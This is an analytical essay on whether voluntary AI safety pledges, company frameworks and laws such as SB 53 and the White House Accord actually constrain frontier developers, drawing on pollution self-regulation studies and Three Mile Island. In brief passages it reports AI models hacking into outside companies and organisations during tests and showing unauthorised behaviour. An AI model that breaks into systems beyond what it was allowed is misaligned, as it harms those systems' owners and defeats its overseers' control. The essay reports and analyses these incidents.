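A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without saying so publicly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness could weaken security. They also point out that at least one company got a yes on each question about weights, so the others could probably disclose more. Some of the scores are too generous to the companies. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

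The scores don't show whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because they were already doing roughly what the commitments described. If so, the 2023 commitments mostly recorded existing practice.

Assessments that rely on companies' own disclosures can also miss serious failures. Google reported in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities. Google made the report after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A researcher who scored Google in July from its public documents could not have known about the hacks.

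### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. The developers seem to have delayed keeping this promise rather than broken it. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed access agreements with the American equivalent by the end of 2024, and five developers now have such agreements.

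In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral from France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

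Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if it couldn't. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) says that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't bring the risk below the threshold. This commitment makes no exception for competition.

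The signatories did not assign anyone to check who met the deadline. Anthropic had already published its framework in September 2023. The clearest failure is Z.ai, which still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also gave Mistral an F in the framework category and told it to publish a full framework.

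To keep the promise, a developer must publish its framework on time and include what the commitments require. They require a procedure that connects a breach of the framework's thresholds to a decision about releasing the model, but the institute's reviewers found no such procedure in xAI's framework. The commitments also say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the reviewers asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds more measurable.

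The commitments also allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give their reasons. A developer could therefore argue that it can openly drop its promise to stop and still comply with the letter of the agreement.

### How independent graders rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, including public documents and survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a D is worth 1.0. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

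| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

Anthropic scored only a C+. The industry did worst on what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company scored above a D+ in that category.

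These grades deserve some caution. They are expert opinions about documents, and the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves. Some of the graders are prominent voices on AI risk, including David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement about it. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks just by disagreeing with the institute or ignoring it. xAI answered the survey in earlier editions but not this time, which may explain some of its fall. Mistral, which publishes models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

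Still, for the four companies that appear in both, the index's ranking roughly matches that of Wang and colleagues, who used different questions and evidence. Both put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two, Google third and Meta fourth, although Wang and colleagues rank OpenAI first and the institute ranks Anthropic first. This makes the rough order fairly believable, even if the absolute grades depend a lot on how strict the graders are.

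### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, linked each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If a model's capabilities required safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would hold the model back until it had them.

Anthropic loosened a smaller promise first. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third, ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force lacked the full definition of ASL-4 that Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current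 policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered detailed tests to give early warning of those capabilities, and these were missing.

Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate from version 3.0 of the policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

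The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. Amodei defended a similar position in November 2026. He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first and that its benefits are very large. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

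The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Its reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff".

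Anthropic is right that a unilateral pause can backfire, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little. But its condition for pausing, a significant lead, is flawed because at most one developer can meet it. If every developer adopted the condition, the others would never have to pause, and in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners, no developer would have to.

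A promise to pause if rivals also pause would work differently, because each company that signed up would give the others a reason to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI moved some way towards such a promise in mid-2026, when both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the institute notes that their proposals require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither company offered to pause first, and neither specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

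### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in about two months. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after further incidents, it again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Then on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

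Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei said that he would extend the delay if the company's safety and security work hadn't gone well enough by January. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that they needed a lot of work, though the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues were serious.

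These decisions were expensive, and they are evidence that developers will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But OpenAI's restraint came mostly after something had gone wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisory group.

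Anthropic said its delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. This makes the delay the better example of voluntary restraint, although Anthropic too had disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up. Smaller research projects are continuing, the company released two new models on 9 November, and its stock market debut ten days later raised $81 billion. Outsiders also can't check whether the training run would otherwise have started on time.

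Anthropic is going to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, and it gives a rough idea of how far a company will go alone. Waiting sets a company back much less when its rivals have to wait too, so the gap isn't hypocritical, and it's about what we would expect from the race game.

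Rivals and governments also cannot count on this kind of restraint. Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, an outsider could at least ask whether Anthropic's safeguards met a published standard and object if the company went ahead anyway. In January 2027 the only standard will be whether Anthropic is satisfied, so a rival deciding whether to slow down has to guess how long Anthropic will take to be satisfied.

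### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei thinks that a responsible company can improve the whole industry by example (he calls this the "Race to the Top"). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He doesn't deny that competition also pushes companies towards carelessness, but he thinks people underestimate the pressure towards responsibility.

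The spread of safety frameworks is good evidence for his theory. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eight months later, 16 companies had promised to write one, and by 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all done so. The use of embedded evaluators may be spreading in the same way. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and according to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's improved grade also fits the theory.

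Anthropic, the leader, does not seem to be pulling the rest of the industry up. If it were, its lead over the average of the other seven companies graded both times should have shrunk, but it grew from 1.27 points to 1.45. Anthropic's own score hardly changed, and four of the five companies that ranked lowest in December 2025 got worse. This is weak evidence, because the period was only seven months and the institute added two indicators and one grader in between.

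The law may also have caused the successes. The institute observes that the leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Companies may have been copying Anthropic, preparing for regulators, or both.

If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because it leads on safety, they have just as much reason to treat its retreat from the pause promise as permission to retreat from theirs. All four leading American developers in the index have weakened such promises. It isn't clear who influenced whom, but none of them seems to have felt much pressure to keep them.

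The race to the top probably works for some practices and not for others. In the race game, going fast always earned a developer 1 more than being careful, so a better reputation has to be worth more than 1 to make being careful the better choice. A developer gives up far less than that by publishing a framework or letting in an evaluator, and a few good recruits could easily make up for it. A long pause may lose a developer more than any number of recruits are worth, and a rival gains the most by continuing while the careful company waits. Anthropic's delay will be a useful test because the sacrifice is substantial and very visible. If other developers postpone training runs in early 2027 without an incident to force them, Amodei's argument will look much stronger.

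Amodei admits to a tension in his strategy. Anthropic has more influence over its rivals if it is ahead of them, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He believes the company's record vindicates the approach, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A critic could accept all of that and still ask whether speeding up the field did more harm than Anthropic's example did good. The grades can't settle this because they measure companies' practices, not how fast the technology is moving.

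### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full.

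| Layer | What the company agrees to do |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or gain unintended access to other systems |
| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed |
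| External auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work |
| Board committee | Appoint an independent committee of directors, who receive reports from the teams and auditors and ensure that problems are fixed |

The signatories' leaders and the administration disagree about how much the Accord achieves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu.

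In their study of the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, target the right companies, and be publicly verifiable. The Accord does best on targeting. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and for most signatories, little of their other AI work matters more for catastrophic risk. But Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, have not signed the Accord.

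The Accord is much weaker on precision. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The four layers don't define how well the controls must work, how independent an auditor must be or how often audits should happen. A company that finds a problem has to fix it but doesn't have to hold the model back in the meantime, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the Seoul commitments.

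The external auditor improves verification compared with 2023, when nobody outside the companies had the job of checking anything. But the auditor reports to the company's directors, and none of the layers requires the company to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if auditors had to be accredited, but her question is fair because a company that can choose any auditor can choose a lenient one.

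By early December, there was some sign of progress on external checks. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a step it had promised before the Accord existed. CNA reported in December that the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, so the main new safeguard was still mostly a plan just over two months after the signing. The federal Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate policy, is due to report by about the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report will cover the risks and opportunities of AI in general, and the force has no stated duty to check whether the six companies have done what they agreed to.

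## Do voluntary measures and binding rules strengthen or weaken each other?

A pledge like the Accord could make a law easier to pass or make one seem unnecessary. The best evidence comes from American studies of industrial pollution. Since 1987, large factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so researchers can compare what companies promised with what they did. Voluntary measures seem to work better when a regulator is watching, but they can also weaken the demand for regulation.

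### A promise without penalties

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required companies to set goals but let each company choose its own, much as AI safety frameworks do.

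Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it hadn't expelled any for falling short by the time two business school researchers studied the programme.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

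Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members, and members did not improve faster than other companies. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

King and Lenox also estimated how much the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990. The table shows the increase in percentage points, calculated from their estimates.

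| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, allowing for lasting differences | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Facilities | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Facilities, allowing for lasting differences | 19.3 | 10.7 |

King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before the programme. The company figures support this, but the facility figures suggest that members' improvement sped up, though by less than non-members' did.

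One possible explanation is that Responsible Care helped non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners focused on the companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates what the programme achieved. Another is that all companies may have been pushed to improve when the government first published the emissions data in June 1989, just before the programme began. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, and so looked dirtier by comparison. And the study is about routine pollution, although an accident ruined the industry's reputation. King and Lenox left out accidents because they are too rare to show much about a company's performance.

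They attribute the poor result to the industry's motive, which was to protect a reputation that all the companies shared. The public couldn't tell a careful member from a careless one, so a careless company could join, benefit from the better image and change little.

The Responsible Care programme did become stricter. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted the industry as replying to the research that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had a direct role in improving Responsible Care. These changes are encouraging, but they took about 13 years from the programme's launch.

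### What the threat of regulation adds

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this as a game in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (working paper 1998, journal article 2000). Companies first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If it does, companies lobby against the law.

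Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to the public, but campaigning for it would cost $4 million. The public would gain $6 million from the campaign, so companies can prevent it by offering voluntary cuts worth slightly more than that. The public comes out a little ahead, and the companies avoid both the stricter law and the lobbying. But pollution is higher than it would have been under the law. If campaigning cost more than $10 million, there would be no threat, and companies would offer nothing. (The full model is more complicated, because voluntary cuts also change what law a campaign would produce.)

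Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals, whose total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of people who belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States where that share was higher had lower releases per dollar of goods that the main polluting industries shipped, after allowing for income, population and other differences.

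People who care about the environment may prefer to live in clean states, which would produce the same pattern without any threat of regulation. The researchers therefore used the part of membership predicted by factors such as education and voting. This helps only if those factors don't affect pollution in other ways, and they probably do. For example, educated residents might embarrass a polluter in the local newspaper without threatening regulation. The study is therefore decent evidence that public pressure reduces pollution, but weaker evidence that fear of regulation is the reason.

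The model also assumes that companies can't take back their voluntary cuts, which matters a lot for AI. Maxwell and colleagues give the example of pollution controls built into a factory's production technology. An AI developer can rewrite a safety framework much more easily, and four of the leading ones have already weakened their promises to pause. In the numerical example, if a company withdraws its cuts after the campaigners have disbanded, the public is left with nothing and has to pay to organise again. The result that people are better off with voluntary cuts than with a fight therefore doesn't apply to promises that companies can withdraw.

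The threat of punishment can also produce promises that companies don't keep. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

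This doesn't necessarily contradict the study of toxic chemicals. Maxwell and his co-authors looked at a general threat across a whole state, while Short and Toffel looked at threats against particular facilities. A facility that volunteers when it already faces an enforcement action may mostly want to end that action, whereas regular inspection gives it a reason to do what it said it would. But facilities weren't assigned to these conditions at random, so the ones that volunteered freely may simply have been better run.

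Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement. This is perhaps their most important finding for AI, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

### Laws that make companies write their own plans

Voluntary planning and legal duties can also be combined. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) examined state laws that required factories to write plans for preventing pollution. Using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared those that had to plan with those that didn't. The plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste.

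This is the most relevant of the pollution studies to California's SB 53, which also makes companies write their own plans. It suggests that a legislature can get results without knowing which safeguards are best. But states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that are hard to adjust for. The result also may not carry over to AI. A factory that has to study its waste often discovers that it is throwing away expensive materials, so cutting waste can pay for itself. An AI developer that studies its risks may find only expensive ways to reduce them.

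### How company practice becomes law

Safety frameworks are the clearest example in AI of voluntary measures and binding rules interacting. They began as a voluntary practice, and legislators have turned them into a legal duty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) finds their basic structure in the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

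The same thing could happen in China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators now require developers to have frameworks.

Wildeford argues that safety rules often begin as voluntary practices. Airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations, and those standards later formed the basis of federal aviation rules. Voluntary use shows legislators that a practice is workable. Aviation had decades to go through this process, and he worries that AI may not. The process has been much faster for AI so far, with SB 53 taking effect 28 months after Anthropic published the first framework.

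It is harder to tell how much the laws are due to companies. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution", in which many of the same companies, academics and campaigners helped draft rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Anthropic wrote a proposal specifically to inform legislators. But governments also contributed ideas, including the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which most of the state bills use as a reference point.

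Legislators also went beyond what companies proposed. All the other frameworks that CSIS compared include security measures, which Anthropic's proposal left out. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, whom the Seoul commitments don't mention. The more demanding additions had less success. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's dropped it from the RAISE Act after fierce industry opposition, though Illinois kept it. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that duty.

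Legislators seem to start from existing practice, to which they can add requirements that are easy to meet and occasionally a difficult one. If so, a developer that voluntarily adopts a demanding practice may do good beyond improving its own safety record, because it makes the practice easier to require.

A developer that already takes voluntary measures may also benefit from a law requiring them. Innes and Sam (2008), economists who studied voluntary pollution cuts, list several reasons a company might make them, including to encourage stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs. Similarly, an AI developer that already pays for outside evaluators loses little if every developer has to, which may be part of the reason some leading developers support legislation. Their support could still be sincere and the law a good one.

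Timing is a weakness of this route. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, one month after SB 53 took effect. The law requires developers to have a framework but not to promise a pause, so legislators preserved the document without its most demanding part.

### Published standards in court

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force without legislation. In a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Wildeford, drawing on a paper about tort law by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that courts often look at what similar companies do. If most leading developers test their models for help with biological weapons before release, a developer that skips this test will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

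But companies can use common practice as a defence. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care to show that it had followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. If every AI developer adopts the same weak safeguard, each can cite the others in its defence. American courts don't have to accept this defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry didn't use them.

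The case for this channel rests mainly on how negligence law works in general. Wildeford doesn't cite a court that has judged a frontier developer by an industry safety framework. The threat of a lawsuit may still influence developers, since their lawyers can read the same negligence cases. This kind of liability also has the same limits as any other when it comes to catastrophes.

### Does a pledge displace a law?

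The most direct evidence on whether voluntary measures displace binding rules comes from survey experiments. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and asked what they thought the government should do. Fairly modest programmes reduced the desire for stricter regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined.

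This worked even on activists and officials, who should recognise such tactics. But answering a survey isn't the same as voting on a bill. Participants read about a programme once, while in real politics opponents would point out its flaws, and a scandal might undo its effect. The experiments show that displacement can happen, but not how often a pledge stops a law that would otherwise have passed.

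A pledge can also have the opposite effect. Wildeford notes that a company that makes one knows the government and the public are watching, and that backsliding can lead to outrage and then regulation. He adds that this depends on people paying attention.

It is reasonable to suspect that the White House Accord was partly meant to displace a law, because Trump has presented self-policing as the way to deal with AI risk. It is less clear whether it had that effect. Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking her federal bill two months after the signing, so the Accord doesn't seem to have satisfied her.

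The Trump administration didn't want a strict law in the first place, which also weakens the idea that the Accord replaced one. CSIS describes it as consistently deregulatory from the start of Trump's second term, and the administration's legislative proposals of March 2026 called for light national rules that would override state laws. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers a model that fits this better. It shows that agreements between governments and companies may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes stronger ones impossible, whereas earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to avoid regulation. On this view, the Accord is more a result of the lack of a law than a cause of it.

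The events of spring 2026 are a more likely case of voluntary measures displacing a binding rule. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require future models with significant security implications to be proven safe before release. In June the White House settled on a voluntary scheme. With five leading developers agreeing to government tests of their models, a mandate may have seemed unnecessary. But the administration's dislike of regulation could explain the decision just as well, and it's hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing what officials said to each other.

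The new Congress will provide a better test. If members who supported a bill before September 2026 now say they want to wait and see how the Accord works, that would be good evidence that the Accord is displacing legislation. If they write its audits into a statute, the Accord will have helped produce binding rules.

### A reason to promise less

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes breaking a promise riskier, so developers also take on more risk when they make one.

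Suppose a promise to pause is worth $10 million to a developer in reputation, and there is a 20% chance that the developer will later want to break it. If breaking it would cost $20 million in bad publicity, the expected cost is $4 million, so the developer makes the promise. If a law adds $50 million in penalties and legal costs for breaking it, the expected cost rises to $14 million, so the developer leaves the promise out of its framework.

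| | Value of the promise | Chance of breaking it | Cost of breaking it | Expected cost | Does the developer promise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No law | $10m | 20% | $20m | $4m | Yes |
| Law | $10m | 20% | $70m | $14m | No |
| Law, and people trust the promise more | $15m | 20% | $70m | $14m | Yes |
| Law, and the developer prepares better | $10m | 10% | $70m | $7m | Yes |

The last two rows show how the law could have a better result. Customers and recruits may value a promise more if a court can enforce it. The developer may also work harder to make sure it can keep the promise, for example by finishing its safeguards earlier, as the legislature presumably hoped. So the theory doesn't settle whether enforcing companies' promises leads them to make weaker ones.

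The timing of Anthropic's retreat fits the pessimistic version, but the worry that less careful rivals would take the lead would have been a reason to drop the promise even without SB 53. The Future of Life Institute observed that developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the pessimistic version and this observation could both be true, because a framework can become longer and more detailed while committing the company to less.

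The idea that the law weakens promises is therefore a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by counting the specific commitments in each developer's frameworks, before and after January 2026, whose breach an outsider could detect. Developers too small for SB 53's heavier duties would be a useful comparison group. Even then, the study would cover only a handful of large companies, and competition between them increased over the same period.

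Legislators can reduce the problem by deciding what a framework must contain. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to define at least one level of risk beyond what current models can reach. Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those that refuse must show that they comply with the underlying law in some other way, so they can't avoid regulation by promising nothing. Massachusetts's pollution planning law, by contrast, required factories to write a plan but didn't require them to carry it out. That removes the penalty for an ambitious plan, but it would probably be too weak for a developer whose plan is the main protection against a catastrophe.

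### When the two have worked together, and whether this applies to AI

The pollution studies suggest that voluntary measures and binding rules reinforce each other when outsiders can see how each company performs and someone can punish poor performers. King and Lenox conclude that an industry programme probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's programme, which had a federal regulator behind it. In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes have clear and impartial checks on members and a way to revise their rules. Short and Toffel's results support the emphasis on inspection, and Bennear's suggest that companies can design their own measures as long as they are required to have some.

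AI has an advantage over the chemical industry because it has only a few frontier developers, compared with about 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's study. This makes it easier to monitor them all, and each has more to lose if the whole industry gets a bad reputation.

The biggest difference is that nobody can measure catastrophic risk the way factories measure emissions. Suppose a rule halves each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%. With five developers, the expected number of catastrophes over 200 years would fall from two to one. Nobody could tell from so few events whether the rule had worked, and an answer would come too late to be useful. Regulators would have to rely on substitutes such as test results, security breaches and near misses. These are useful, but a developer could improve its test results without becoming safer, and the link between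 near misses and catastrophes is mostly guesswork.

The studies also measure averages. If 90% of chemical plants halve their emissions and the rest do nothing, the total falls by 45% (assuming the plants are the same size), and most people would call the policy a success. If four out of five AI developers become very careful and the fifth doesn't, the chance of a catastrophe may hardly fall, especially if the fifth posed most of the risk. So the evidence that companies that comply poorly with rules are the least likely to keep their promises is much more worrying for AI than for pollution.

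Learning by failure is also more dangerous with AI. Responsible Care's first decade without outside verification was tolerable because the harm was some extra pollution each year, and the industry could correct the mistake later. An AI pledge that delays an effective law by ten years might do far more harm. This is a reason to write inspection and penalties into law, at least for the few failures that nobody could correct afterwards, before anyone knows whether voluntary measures would have worked. For the rest, including most of the detail about how to test models and write frameworks, there is time to let companies experiment first and make the good ideas compulsory later.

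## What happened in other industries when one side was missing or weak?

The pollution studies measure how companies behave in ordinary years, so they reveal little about disasters. Official inquiries into past disasters provide some of the missing evidence. Each inquiry covers a single case and cannot show what would have happened under different rules, but investigators often found out what the companies and regulators had known beforehand.

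American nuclear plants before 1979 had a regulator but no industry body to police them. From 2004, the big investment banks had a supervisor whose oversight they could withdraw from at will. Boeing's regulator relied on Boeing's own employees for much of its checking.

### Three Mile Island and the limits of compliance

On 28 March 1979, fairly small equipment failures at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania confused its operators, and the reactor suffered severe damage. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to find out why.

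The Kemeny Commission blamed people and organisations more than machines. According to *Attitudes and Practices*, a chapter of its report, the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. Engineers and regulators had worked hard on the worst equipment failures they could think of, such as a break in a huge pipe, which needs a response so fast that machines have to make it. The industry had paid much less attention to smaller failures, which can unfold slowly and leave the decisions to operators, although combinations of small failures happen much more often.

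AI developers could make the same mistake. Their safety frameworks concentrate on extreme dangers such as biological weapons, but trouble can also start in a developer's everyday work. For example, Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies while Google was testing it.

The commission also thought that the rules had become part of the problem. They were so complex that complying with them took immense effort, and people came to treat compliance as if it were safety. For example, the training of the plant's operators met the standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but the Kemeny Commission called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. The Kemeny Commission's chapter on the agency, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describes how the NRC could also put off a difficult problem by labelling it "generic". The company applying for a licence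 then didn't have to solve the problem before getting one, and the NRC had no strict procedure to make sure that anyone else solved it.

Regulation was also bad at Three Mile Island, so the accident is not a clean test of regulation without self-governance. A better regulator might have demanded better training. The penalties were also weak. Time reports that the NRC proposed to fine the plant's owner $155,000, the most the law allowed.

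Still, the Kemeny Commission doubted that even good rules would be enough. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended strict public standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the power companies had just created, might do this.

### How INPO inspects its members

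Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. INPO describes its methods in part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Around a third of its technical staff are on loan, mostly from American power companies, usually for 18 to 24 months.

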